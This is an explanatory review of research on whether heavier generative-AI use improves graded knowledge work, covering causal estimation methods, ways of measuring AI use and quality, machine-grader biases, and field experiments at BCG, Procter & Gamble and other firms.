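# How heavier use of generative AI affects the quality of knowledge work, on average and across workers

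## What counts as heavier use and better work

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces new text, images or computer code on request. The most common form in office work is the large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text and which people use through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Workers use these models to draft memos, summarise documents, write code and answer customers. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, economists and management scholars have studied whether using these models improves the work, whether heavier use improves it further, and whether the same amount of help benefits some workers more than others.

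*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) defines knowledge work as non-routine, mentally demanding activity that creates, applies or combines specialised expertise. Management consulting, financial analysis, law and programming clearly fit this definition, while answering refund queries from a list of standard procedures fits it less well. Some of the largest field experiments come from customer service, so applying their results to consulting or law requires caution.

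"Better" work here means work that gets a higher score from human or machine graders, who ideally don't know how the worker made it. This score is different from speed or accuracy, and a fluent report can score well for its reasoning while reaching the wrong conclusion. Scores are also usually ordinal, which means they rank work, but the step from 2 to 3 may not be the same size as the step from 3 to 4. The invented examples below treat the steps as equal to keep the arithmetic simple.

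"Heavier use" is harder to define, because it could mean more days with the tool, more questions to it or more of its text in the result. The measure closest to the finished work is AI content use, which *Precision Proactivity* (Lepine, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines as how much material from the model's answers, accurate or not, appears in the final report. By this standard, an analyst who discusses a report with a chatbot all afternoon but keeps none of its output has used no AI content, even if the discussion improved the report. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies customer service staff at the Chinese retailer Alibaba and uses a coarser measure, the share of a day's chats in which a staff member sent an AI suggestion, edited or not.

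### Access, use and one more unit of use

Whether AI improves work is really three questions. A firm considering buying licences needs to know how grades change when its staff get the tool, including the staff who ignore it. An analyst who has never used the chatbot needs to know what effect using it would have. An analyst who already relies on it for a third of each report needs to know the effect of using it for another tenth. The answers can differ in size and even in sign. A tool may help everyone who uses it but barely change the firm's average because few people use it, and light use may improve work even when heavy use makes it worse.

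Access is the easiest of these to study because researchers can assign it at random. Random assignment ignores ability, diligence and enthusiasm for technology, so the groups with and without the tool are similar on average, and larger groups are more closely matched. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that researchers can therefore treat the difference in outcomes between the groups as an effect of the AI. This difference is the access effect. Statisticians call it the intention-to-treat effect because it compares people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the tool.

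People who have access to an AI tool but never use it pull the access effect towards zero. In the Alibaba experiment, 17.9% of the agents with access never used the assistant, while 6.2% used it in every chat. Because of this dilution, *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which studies an AI tool for writing cover letters, treats the access effect as a lower bound on the effect of use. That holds when use helps, but when use does harm, the dilution makes the harm look smaller than it is.

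Comparing people who used the tool with people who did not is an unsound way to undo the dilution, because it discards the randomisation. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from a network of political scientists, gives an example in which 100 people are randomly assigned to a treatment and another 100 serve as controls. If 20 of those assigned to the treatment do not take it, the comparison is between 80 treated people and 120 untreated ones. The 20 are unlikely to be a random draw from their group, since they may be the busiest or the most confident.

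A better route keeps the groups whole and rescales the result. Suppose, with invented grades, that the 100 people with an AI tool average 3.4 and the 100 without it average 3.0. The access effect is 0.4. If having the tool made no difference to the 20 who never opened it, all of the gain came from the other 80, and their average gain must have been 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. In general:

effect on those whom access induces to use AI = (average grade with access − average grade without) ÷ (share using AI with access − share using AI without)

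Economists call these people compliers and the result the local average treatment effect. Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens worked out in the 1990s when the calculation is valid. *Bridging Methodologies* (Girard and Guyonvarch, 2024) describes this work as the main reason Angrist and Imbens won the Nobel Prize. Some papers, including *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), report the rescaled figure as the effect of "treatment on the treated".

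Ni and colleagues list four conditions. Access to AI must be random, it must change how much people use AI, it must affect outcomes only through that use, and it must not make anyone use AI less. An experiment that gives out a real tool by lottery meets the first two almost automatically. The third can fail if, for example, a worker relaxes because help is available but never uses it. Ni and colleagues looked for such side effects among the agents who never used the assistant and found no statistically significant ones, which is reassuring but doesn't rule them out.

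D'Haultfoeuille (2022) notes in *2021 Nobel lecture* that the fourth condition is safest when members of the control group cannot get the treatment at all. In chatbot studies, they often can. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers looked for covert AI use in the control group, partly by checking for jumps of more than 75 words between saved snapshots of a text. When control workers use their own chatbots, the access effect is the effect of the employer's tool beyond that of whatever people were already using.

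The word "local" also means that the estimate applies only to people whose behaviour changed because of an offer or other push. In a computing-course example from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2021), some people skip the course even when they have an offer, others would have taken it anyway, and the researcher cannot tell which individuals the offer swayed. Different pushes sway different people, so workers who start using AI because a licence is free may gain more or less than those who start because a manager insists.

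Studies use different grading scales, so researchers often restate effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely grades spread around their average. If grades without AI have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a gain of 0.4 points is half a standard deviation. If the grades follow a bell curve, that gain would lift an average worker to about the 69th percentile of the group without AI. An effect measured this way also depends on who took part. In a very uniform group with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the same 0.4-point gain would count as a full standard deviation.

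The effect of one more unit of use is a separate quantity. Let *Y*(*d*) be the grade a worker would get with an amount *d* of AI content. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021) distinguishes the level effect of a dose, *Y*(*d*) − *Y*(0), from the causal response, the change in *Y* for a small increase at *d*. Both are use effects, and they are the same only when use is all or nothing. A lottery for access moves people from zero to whatever amount they choose, so it provides little evidence about the effect of one more unit on someone who already uses a lot. Ni and colleagues report effects per unit of use, but one unit means going from no chats to all of them, and the average was 0.287. Treating their estimate as the effect of full use assumes that the relationship between use and outcome stays linear far beyond most agents' level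 of use.

Knowing the level effect at two doses is also not enough to determine the effect of raising the dose. Suppose that heavy users gain 0.8 points from work with 60% AI content and light users gain 0.3 from work with 20%. If the heavy users would have gained 0.6 at 20%, the extra AI content brought them only 0.2 of the 0.5-point difference between the groups. The other 0.3 arises because heavy users gain more than light users at the same dose. Callaway and colleagues call this part selection bias, and it can arise even when both groups would have fared identically without the treatment. Yu (2026), in *Two Margins in Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, shows that a standard regression on the dose blends the two quantities, and recommends reporting them separately.

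### Heavy users against light users

Researchers seldom control how much AI content people put into their work. Instead, they observe how much people choose to use and compare the grades. These comparisons are open to confounding, in which something else affects both the amount of use and the grade, and its influence is mistaken for an effect of AI.

Comparing heavy with light users can mislead because they may differ in ability, effort and the difficulty of their tasks. At Alibaba, agents with lower customer ratings before the experiment tended to use the assistant more, so a plain comparison there would make AI look worse than it is. Elsewhere the most capable people may adopt AI first, which would make it look better than it is. Effort can also bias the comparison in either direction. A conscientious analyst may question the model at length, use much of its output and revise everything,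 while a hurried one pastes in the first answer. Both end up with a lot of AI content but very different grades. Task difficulty matters too, because people may give the model the routine parts, which would have scored well anyway, or use it only when they are stuck.

Comparing each person with themselves removes some of this. In the invented table below, two analysts each write two parts of a report.

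| Worker | Part of the report | AI content use | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Market overview | 10% | 4.0 |
| Anna | Cash-flow forecast | 30% | 4.4 |
| Ben | Market overview | 60% | 2.4 |
| Ben | Cash-flow forecast | 80% | 2.8 |

A between-worker comparison compares Anna's averages with Ben's. Anna's grade is 4.2 with 20% AI content and Ben's is 2.6 with 70%, so the heavier user scores 1.6 points lower. A within-worker comparison compares each worker's forecast with their own overview. Anna and Ben each score 0.4 points higher on the part with 20 percentage points more AI content. A straight line fitted to all four rows, ignoring who wrote them, would slope downwards by about a quarter of a point for every ten percentage points of AI content, although both workers did better where they used more.

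The within-worker figure is more believable because Anna's general ability is the same in both of her rows, but it is still not the effect of using AI. The forecast may have been the easier part to do well, in which case the 0.4 would have appeared without any AI. With more workers and more parts, a researcher can correct for difficulty that everyone shares by subtracting the usual grade for each part. This doesn't remove differences specific to one person on one part. If Ben relies on the model for forecasting because he knows he is weak at it, his own record will understate how much the model helped him.

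### Averaging the worker and the draft

A small model helps to show why the same increase in use can be worth different amounts to different people. It is an illustration and not a finding. Let *w* be the share of the work that comes from an AI draft, and let the grade be a weighted average:

grade = (1 − *w*) × own quality + *w* × quality of the AI draft

If a draft has a quality of 4.0, raising *w* from 0 to 0.5 moves a worker whose own quality is 2.5 up to 3.25, a gain of 0.75. A worker at 3.8 moves to 3.9, a gain of 0.1. If the draft's quality is only 2.0, the same increase in *w* lowers the weaker worker's result by 0.25 and the stronger worker's by 0.9.

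The return to an extra unit of *w* is the quality of the draft minus the worker's own quality. Each worker therefore has a separate slope, as in a random-slopes model, even though all workers are equally skilled at using AI. The model also narrows the gap between workers whether the draft is good or bad. The two workers start 1.3 points apart and end 0.65 apart in both cases, because the weaker one catches up when the draft is good and the stronger one falls further when it is bad. A smaller gap is thus not evidence by itself that AI improved anyone's work.

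The model leaves out choosing, checking and editing, which are most of what a skilled user does. A worker who could always tell which version was better would use the draft only when it beat their own attempt, so having it would never make the result worse. Checking catches errors that averaging would let through, and editing can produce something better than either the draft or the worker's unaided attempt. All three take judgement, and often the same expertise as doing the task alone, so the stronger worker may avoid the 0.9 loss. The model also holds the worker's own quality fixed, though people may try less hard when they have a draft available.

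Whether a draft is worth 4.0 or 2.0 depends on the task, and it is hard to guess which tasks will produce good drafts. Dell'Acqua and colleagues named this pattern the "jagged technological frontier" in their experiment with management consultants. The frontier is an uneven boundary between tasks that a given AI model does well and tasks that it does badly. Two tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it, even within one assignment. In the averaging model, the boundary also depends on the worker, since a draft worth 3.0 would help the worker at 2.5 and harm the one at 3.8. It also moves over time, as a new AI model can do well on a task that the old one did badly. An estimate of how heavier use affects quality is therefore specific to the AI model, the mix of tasks and the workers studied.

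## How AI use and work quality are measured

To estimate the effect of heavier use, a researcher has to measure how much AI went into each piece of work and how good the work is. Random errors in the grades make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. Random errors in the measure of use bias the estimate towards zero, because some of the recorded differences in use aren't real. The most serious errors raise both measurements together, because they can create a link between use and quality where there is none.

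### Surveys, message counts and edits

The easiest way to measure AI use is to ask people how often they use it. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) asked 297 people in a writing experiment whether they used AI monthly, weekly or daily. Such answers don't show how much AI contributed to a particular document, and their accuracy depends on people's memory and honesty.

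Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, studied 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. All had Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and only their instructions and training differed. The researchers relied on employees' own reports to tell which pairs had used Copilot together as instructed. Of the 194 people given that instruction, 29 didn't answer the questions. The researchers treat comparisons based on the answers as purely descriptive.

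Chat logs don't depend on people's memory, and they make messages easy to count, but people who send the same number of messages may keep different amounts of the model's text. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, participants with more education and those with less both sent almost three messages on average and asked for help with about 61% of the task's components, but those with less education were 10 percentage points more likely to paste the AI's text into their answer unchanged.

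Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the model's output into the submitted text. Changing "Sales fell sharply in 2023" to "Sales fell in 2023" takes one deletion, so the distance in words is 1. The measure works well for light editing of a single draft but badly when someone moves or rewords text. Moving a paragraph counts as deleting it and writing it again, and "Revenue dropped steeply last year" has no word in common with "Sales fell sharply in 2023", though the idea is the same.

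Saved drafts can reveal AI use that isn't visible in the final text. In the education-gap experiment, snapshots taken every minute recorded pasted drafts even if the participant later rewrote them. The researchers estimated that 13% of the control group had secretly used AI. They had direct evidence for about half of these participants, such as emojis or leftover chat text.

### Matching text by meaning

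Semantic matching is meant to catch rewording as well as copying. *Evaluations at Work* (Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues, 2025) used it in a study of 34 freelancers with experience in finance or accounting. Each had up to ten hours to value a fictitious tyre manufacturer with ChatGPT's help. The researchers first labelled 2,183 pages of chats by hand, marking which of 116 subtasks each part concerned. They then split the chats and the reports into overlapping passages of 20, 50 and 100 words, and a language model scored how similar the passages were. They used several lengths because a borrowed sentence can be hard to detect in a long passage of otherwise unrelated text, while a short passage loses context.

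The final score for each subtask also included counts of the words and numbers that ChatGPT's responses shared with the report. Shared numbers are good evidence of borrowing, because two texts are much less likely to share "4,317" by chance than "growth". The researchers left out years and small numbers such as those in headings and lists.

A March 2026 version of the study matches sentences instead, using software to score the similarity between each sentence in ChatGPT's responses and each sentence in the report. Only pairs above a threshold count as matches, and a cap on matches per sentence prevents a single generic sentence from accounting for a whole response. The coverage score is the share of sentences with a match, and the continuity score reflects whether the matched sentences form unbroken runs, as they do when someone pastes a paragraph.

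The invented example below shows a 10-sentence response and a 20-sentence section of an analyst's report. The threshold is 0.7, and each report sentence can have only one match.

| AI sentence | Closest report sentence | Similarity | Match? | What the analyst did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.93 | Yes | Pasted it |
| 2 | 5 | 0.88 | Yes | Pasted it |
| 3 | 6 | 0.81 | Yes | Pasted and edited it |
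| 4 | 11 | 0.42 | No | Ignored it |
| 5 | 6 | 0.76 | No, 6 already has a match | Ignored it, as it repeats AI sentence 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.38 | No | Ignored it |
| 7 | 14 | 0.90 | Yes | Pasted it |
| 8 | 15 | 0.85 | Yes | Pasted it |
| 9 | 16 | 0.55 | No | Used the idea in new words |
| 10 | 19 | 0.74 | Yes | Took the same figure from the firm's accounts |

Six of the ten AI sentences have a match, so coverage is 60%, which measures how much of the AI's answer the analyst kept. Dividing the six matches by the 20 sentences in the report section instead gives 30%, which measures how much of the section came from AI. The matches form three runs (sentences 1 to 3, 7 to 8, and 10), with an average length of two sentences.

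Principal component analysis then combines the two scores. It finds the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the variation between pieces of work. With two scores that tend to rise together, both expressed in standard deviations from their averages, the result is simple:

combined score = (coverage + continuity) ÷ √2

Suppose coverage averages 30% across all the work, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and run length averages 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The analyst is 1.5 standard deviations above average on coverage and 1.0 above on run length, for a combined score of about 1.8. A colleague whose six matches are sentences 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10 has the same coverage but an average run length of 1.2, for a combined score of about 0.6.

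The combined score has no natural unit, so a one-point increase doesn't correspond to a fixed percentage of AI text and can't be compared with a one-point increase in another study. In the 2026 data, the score ranges from −1.2 to 4.9, with a median of −0.5, so most parts of the reports had little AI content and a few had a lot.

Two rows of the table are wrong. Sentence 9 isn't counted as AI content, although the analyst took the idea from the AI, because the wording changed too much for a match. Sentence 10 is counted, although the analyst and the model both took the figure from the company's accounts. The two errors cancel out in coverage here, but they may not in other cases. Changing the threshold doesn't fix both errors, because at 0.5 both sentences count and at 0.8 neither does. People's own words can also be counted as AI content when they paste a draft into the chat for polishing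 and the model returns those words.

These errors can also vary with skill. An expert who rewrites everything the AI produces will appear to use less AI than a novice who pastes in the same output, and the expert's report may well get the higher grade. Heavy use would then look worse than it is.

The matching also leaves out any subtask that a participant never raised with ChatGPT, so the analysis can compare subtasks with more and less AI content, but not AI-assisted subtasks with those that people did alone. The main analysis includes 1,344 of the 3,434 possible combinations of participant and subtask.

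### Rubrics, ratings and comparisons

In the education-gap experiment, participants answered an email from a boss about a business problem. The rubric, a list of what earns points, allowed up to 10 points for content and 10 for writing. Content earned up to 6 points for diagnosing the problem and up to 4 for a solution, but a solution that ignored the root cause earned nothing. Writing earned points for organisation, clarity, spelling and grammar, and tone. Content counted for two thirds of the overall grade.

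The weights a rubric gives to writing and content affect how helpful AI appears. If AI raises someone's writing score from 5 to 8 and leaves their content score at 5, the overall grade rises from 5 to 6 when writing counts for a third of it, and to 6.5 when the two count equally. Neither weighting is wrong, since an employer may care about clear writing, but grades from different rubrics may measure different things.

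When work has no clear right answer, researchers often ask experts to rate it. Lepine and colleagues hired seven graders with an average of 17 years in finance and accounting, most of whom had supervised others' work. The graders rated each subtask's completeness, quality and room for improvement on five-point scales, and judged whether the subtask was satisfactory. Grading subtasks separately allows comparisons within workers but is tiring, so the researchers recommend using few criteria. Graders may also interpret the scales differently.

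Paired comparison avoids the need for a shared standard. The grader reads two answers and picks the better one, and a formula turns many such choices into a ranking. One such formula is Elo, which chess organisations use to rate players. It raises an answer's rating more for beating a highly rated answer than for beating a low-rated one. Paired comparison can separate two excellent answers that would both get full marks under a rubric, but it is laborious. The 1,174 answers in the education-gap experiment would make almost 690,000 pairs, though Elo needs only a fraction of them.

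Graders can sometimes recognize AI text even when they aren't told who had AI. The education-gap researchers had two economics students grade a sample of answers without telling them that some participants had an AI assistant. They also told the students not to become suspicious of very good answers or mark them down for looking AI-written. That instruction guards against a penalty for suspected AI use, but the graders could still guess who had the assistant.

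### How closely graders agree

If two graders give the same document very different scores, at least one of the scores is a poor measure of its quality. Researchers summarise agreement between graders with two main statistics. One is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between documents rather than from the graders. It is 1 if graders always give the same score and close to 0 if their scores are unrelated to the document.

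Weighted kappa measures how much more often graders agree than they would by chance. Raw agreement can be misleading because two graders who each give a 4 to nine out of ten documents would agree more than 80% of the time even if they assigned those grades at random. Kappa is 0 when graders do no better than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The weights make a disagreement between 1 and 5 count for more than one between 3 and 4.

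At Gap Inc., eight trained raters worked in pairs, and 61 documents received complete scores from two people. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.47, so less than half of the variation in scores reflected differences between the documents. The weighted kappa was 0.21, which means the raters disagreed only about a fifth less than chance would predict. Farach and colleagues attribute the low agreement to an ambiguous rubric, which required judgements such as whether a plan contained "non-obvious insight".

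Noisy grades like these shrink effects measured in standard deviations, because disagreement between graders adds to the spread of scores, but they don't bias a comparison of average scores in points. With an ICC of 0.47, a gain of half a standard deviation in true quality would appear as a gain of about a third of a standard deviation. Averaging several graders' scores reduces this shrinkage.

### Machine graders

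Large language models now do much of the grading because they can score hundreds of documents cheaply. Farach and colleagues scored each document three times with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and took the median. On a sample of 176 documents, its scores correlated at 0.92 with those of the larger GPT-4o. The two models agreed far more closely than the human raters did, but related models may make the same mistakes.

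The comparison with human raters was less reassuring. The machine scored documents 4.9 points higher on average, on scales that went up to 22 for one task and 20 for the other. It ranked documents in a similar order to the humans on the first task, a plan for adopting AI (rank correlation 0.79), but less so on the second, a response to concerns about AI (0.58). The weighted kappas between machine and human scores were negative, which is hard to reconcile with these positive correlations.

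The generous scoring also created a ceiling. On the second task, the machine gave 68% of documents the maximum score of 20, while human graders gave an average of 11.8. A ceiling hides improvements in the best work, which can make AI look more equalising than it is. Suppose AI improves two people's work by 4 points each, from 12 to 16 and from 18 to 22. On a 20-point scale, the stronger worker's measured gain is only 2, so the gap appears to narrow. A ceiling was much less of a risk in the education-gap experiment, where about 13% of participants with less education and 21% of those with more reached the top band when they had AI.

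That experiment's machine scores also had better support. The researchers averaged ten runs of GPT-5-mini with a detailed rubric for each version of the task. The two students independently graded a random 10% of the answers, and their scores correlated above 0.9 with the machine's. An outside researcher then tried other scoring methods without seeing the detailed rubric. Two rubric-based versions also correlated above 0.9 with the main score, and an Elo ranking correlated at 0.78. The task probably made agreement easier, since a diagnosis with an identifiable root cause is easier to grade than strategic insight. The students used the same detailed rubric as the machine, so their agreement shows that the rubric is clear, but not that it rewards the right things.

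### Length, layout and AI style

At Gap Inc., the scores the machine gave rose with word count, with a correlation of 0.65 on the first task and 0.44 on the second. Longer plans may contain more useful detail, and the rubric gave points for each additional opportunity and risk up to a limit, so the correlations don't prove bias toward length. Separating the two explanations would require knowing whether human scores rose as steeply with length.

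Kewenig and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for layout. Participants in their experiment wrote essays with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.4 graded them. Some participants had an interface that helped them set goals and plan before drafting, and their essays contained more headings. In a first round of grading, headings and section marks helped predict GPT-5.4's scores even after the researchers accounted for human scores for a sample of the essays. The human raters had seen the same formatting, so it apparently raised GPT-5.4's scores more than theirs. The researchers then removed the formatting and graded all 594 essays again.

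A machine grader could also score AI-written text higher for its phrasing, which is harder to remove. The education-gap experiment allows a partial test, because an OpenAI model both assisted the participants and graded their work, and the researchers also tried other graders. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a somewhat larger estimate of AI's benefit than the OpenAI model did, and Google's Gemini Flash 3.0 gave a somewhat smaller one. These results give no clear sign that the OpenAI grader was biased towards text from its own company's model, but all three graders could be biased towards AI writing in general.

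Any of these preferences would inflate the measured benefit of heavier use. In the case of length:

measured benefit = true benefit + (points per extra word × extra words due to AI)

If a grader gives 0.1 points for every 100 words regardless of what they contain, and using AI throughout makes a report 500 words longer, the benefit of AI will look 0.5 points larger than it is. Randomising access to AI doesn't remove this error, and neither does comparing workers with themselves, because the extra points depend on the report's length and not on who wrote it. The measure of AI use can add to the error. In *Evaluations at Work*, the count of words shared between the report and the chat tends to rise with the report's length, since a longer report has more chances to match. If graders also reward length, measured use and grades will rise together even when the AI contributed nothing.

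Adjusting for length only partly solves the problem of bias. At Gap Inc., the adjustment reduced the difference between the two groups on the first task by a third. But if AI lengthens a report by adding useful analysis, the adjustment removes part of the real benefit along with the bias.

High agreement with human graders doesn't rule out such a bias either. A machine might match human grades exactly, except for adding one point to every AI-assisted answer. If the human grades had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and half the answers were AI-assisted but no better than the rest, the correlation between machine and human grades would still be about 0.98, but the machine's grades would show a one-point benefit that didn't exist. A better test is whether the machine's scores exceed human scores by the same amount for work with a lot of AI content and work with little. Farach and colleagues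 found no significant difference in this excess between their two groups, but both groups had Copilot, so the result is weak evidence on whether the machine favors AI text.

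## What random access to AI does to graded quality

In most experiments that randomly assign access to an AI tool, people with access produce higher-graded work on average. The gain varies a lot between tasks, and on some tasks access makes the work worse.

### Writing and consulting tasks in 2023

For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang ran one of the first such experiments in January and February 2023, within three months of ChatGPT's release. They recruited 453 college-educated professionals online, including marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers. Each person did two 20- to 30-minute writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the two tasks, a random half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5,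 and learned that they could use it for the second task. The other half signed up for Overleaf, an editor for technical documents, so that both groups had a similar chore.

Three experienced people from the same occupation graded each text from 1 to 7 without knowing who had ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group scored 18% higher, or 0.45 standard deviations, and took 40% less time. The graders also marked writing, content and originality separately, and all three rose by similar amounts, so the gain went beyond smoother prose.

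Because people with ChatGPT stopped sooner, the comparison mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of working less. Noy and Zhang therefore made a fifth of the participants spend exactly 15 minutes on each task. The gain in this group was 0.33 standard deviations, close to the main result, but the group was too small for the gain to be statistically significant.

About 80% of the ChatGPT group used it on the second task, compared with 10–20% of the control group, so access changed the behaviour of 60–70% of people. Dividing 0.45 by that share gives an effect of 0.64 to 0.75 standard deviations for people who used ChatGPT because they were given access. The tasks also suited ChatGPT because they called for clear, persuasive and fairly generic writing, without the precise facts or knowledge of a particular company that GPT-3.5 couldn't reliably supply.

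*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports an experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) that used harder tasks and a stronger model. Its 758 participants were about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. They all did a first task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course of videos and documents on prompting. The bottom 5% of performers lost a form of recognition that affects bonuses, and the researchers named the top 20% to their supervisors.

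About half of the consultants, 385 people, worked through 18 linked tasks on launching a new shoe. They proposed ideas, divided the market into segments, drafted a press release and wrote a memo to inspire employees. The researchers had tested the tasks to make sure GPT-4 could answer them well from simple prompts, and they called such tasks "inside the frontier".

Three business school students graded each answer from 1 to 10, and each consultant's score was the average grade for the answers they gave. Consultants without AI averaged 4.38, those with GPT-4 averaged 5.68 (29.9% higher), and those who also had the training averaged 5.86 (33.9% higher). The consultants with GPT-4 also completed 12% more of the tasks and worked about 25% faster. Almost all of them (97.6%) used it at least once, so the effect of having access is close to the effect of using GPT-4 as much as these consultants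 chose to.

The 2026 journal article on this experiment puts the average gain in quality at 32%, but many accounts give a larger figure. The 2023 working paper reported a gain of more than 40%. BCG used 40% in its summary, and *Harnessing Abundance* (2026), a paper on creative work with AI, still repeats the working paper's number. The journal article's figures for speed and completed tasks are the same as the working paper's.

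Dell'Acqua and colleagues also checked whether the business students had just been impressed by AI prose. Three design students with experience in footwear regraded the answers to all 18 tasks, again without knowing who had AI, and found slightly larger gains of 1.61 and 1.75 points. Adjusting for spelling and grammar mistakes made almost no difference. The result is therefore unlikely to reflect the tastes of one set of graders, though both sets read the same polished text and could both have overrated it.

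The gain was smaller when design students rated individual shoe ideas for creativity, ignoring spelling and grammar. GPT-4 raised these scores by 0.47 points (11.7%), and by 0.57 points (14%) with training. Some of the larger gain in the main results may therefore come from how fully people developed and presented their ideas. *Harnessing Abundance* notes that consultants with AI also produced more similar ideas. Graders who score one answer at a time have no reason to penalise this similarity, but it may matter to a firm that wants a wide range of ideas.

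### Losses outside the frontier

The other 373 BCG consultants received a business case of the kind the firm uses in job interviews. They had to use a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders to tell the chief executive which brand had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when given the instructions and all the material, as the researchers intended when they designed the case.

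| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.4% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Coherence of the argument (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

The share of correct recommendations was 19 percentage points lower across the two groups with GPT-4 than among people without AI, 84.4% of whom were right. This is a relative drop of about 23%, although the article's abstract describes it as "19% less likely".

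Consultants with GPT-4 chose the wrong brand more often, but their recommendations scored higher for coherence, even among those who chose wrong. The graders were BCG consultants and business school students, who scored how clear, persuasive and well structured each recommendation was without knowing which brand was the right choice. A manager who judged the reports by their reasoning alone would have preferred the groups that were wrong more often. Whether AI improved this work depends on whether quality means correctness or coherence.

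Consultants given GPT-4 and training did worse than those given GPT-4 alone, which is surprising because training had helped slightly with the shoe tasks. Perhaps training made people trust GPT-4 more, and the trained consultants did spend less time on the case. But the gap of about 11 percentage points is not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.08), so it may be partly or wholly due to chance.

The 19-point fall also comes from a single case, which the researchers designed so that GPT-4, as it stood in April 2023, would fail. The result shows that access can seriously harm the work of skilled people, but not how often that happens or how large a typical loss is. Newer models may well solve that case, but the same harm can arise wherever an AI system gives a convincing wrong answer to a question that most workers would have got right.

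*Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026) reports more recent evidence of a loss, from an experiment with 128 knowledge workers at a multinational industrial company. They did three tasks, either with or without generative AI. The tasks were roughly finding information (knowledge acquisition), putting it into usable form (packaging) and producing something new (creation). AI made people faster at all three. Quality rose for packaging and creation but fell for acquisition, where it also became more uneven.

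This result complements the BCG case because the three tasks were meant to represent knowledge work. It suggests that losses can occur even when a task isn't carefully designed to mislead, and that people may encounter them early in an ordinary assignment. An analyst who uses AI both to gather facts and to write them up could produce a better-written report based on weaker evidence. The experiment is small, though, and the boundary it found may reflect the particular tasks more than the three categories.

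### Product development alone and in pairs

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026) reports a larger experiment that the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble ran between May and July 2024. In a one-day online workshop, 791 employees from research and development and from commercial roles developed proposals for real needs of their business units, such as new products or packaging. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, and with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from a commercial role. Everyone with AI first had an hour of training in how to use it.

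Experts in business and technology scored each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing how it was made, and most proposals received at least three scores. The baseline is a person working alone without AI:

- A pair without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher.
- A person with AI scored 0.37 higher.
- A pair with AI scored 0.39 higher.

AI therefore helped a person working alone at least as much as a colleague did. For people who already had a colleague, AI added only about 0.15 standard deviations, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.24). With 115 and 126 pairs in the two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

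Length may bias these scores. People working alone wrote about 380 words without AI and almost 890 with it, so even a slight preference for longer proposals would favor the AI group.

Each person or pair first came up with five ideas, then chose one and developed it. AI raised the average quality of the five ideas but didn't help people choose among them. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half of the time, while people and pairs with AI did so about 37% of the time. The ideas chosen by those with AI were still better because they had better ideas to choose from. As in the BCG experiment, AI helped more with producing material than with judging it, this time within a single assignment.

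### Tasks beyond people's own skills

Two other trials gave people work they had never learned to do. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues studied BCG consultants who attempted data science tasks that BCG would normally give to a data scientist. Most of the consultants had no coding experience. Each received two of three 90-minute tasks, which covered coding, statistics and prediction. One group had ChatGPT with GPT-4 and 20 minutes of training in using it. The control group had 20 minutes of training in using Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and other public resources.

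The researchers measured the consultants' performance against that of BCG data scientists working without AI. Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the control group on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on prediction, but they still didn't match the data scientists overall. They did no better than the control group when they later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, so their gains on the tasks didn't come from learning.

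The researchers had designed these tasks so that ChatGPT couldn't solve them alone. The strategy case at BCG was designed the same way, yet access to AI improved results on these tasks and worsened them on the strategy case. A likely reason is the difference in how well people did without AI. In the strategy case, 84% of consultants got the right answer unaided, so a wrong suggestion could mislead many who would otherwise have been right. Consultants who can't code would do poorly on a coding task without AI, so flawed code can't lower their results much. Errors may also be easier to notice in a program that fails to run than in a persuasive recommendation.

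The size of the gains is less certain than their direction because many people dropped out. The trial involved 986 consultants, of whom 573 make up the main sample and 487 submitted work. Randomly assigned groups stop being comparable if different kinds of people leave each one. The measured gain would be too small if weak coders gave up more often without ChatGPT, because those left in the control group would be unusually able. It would be too large if people who got poor results from ChatGPT became discouraged and left. Drop-out was a smaller problem for Noy and Zhang, who lost 11% of the ChatGPT group and 6% of the control group.

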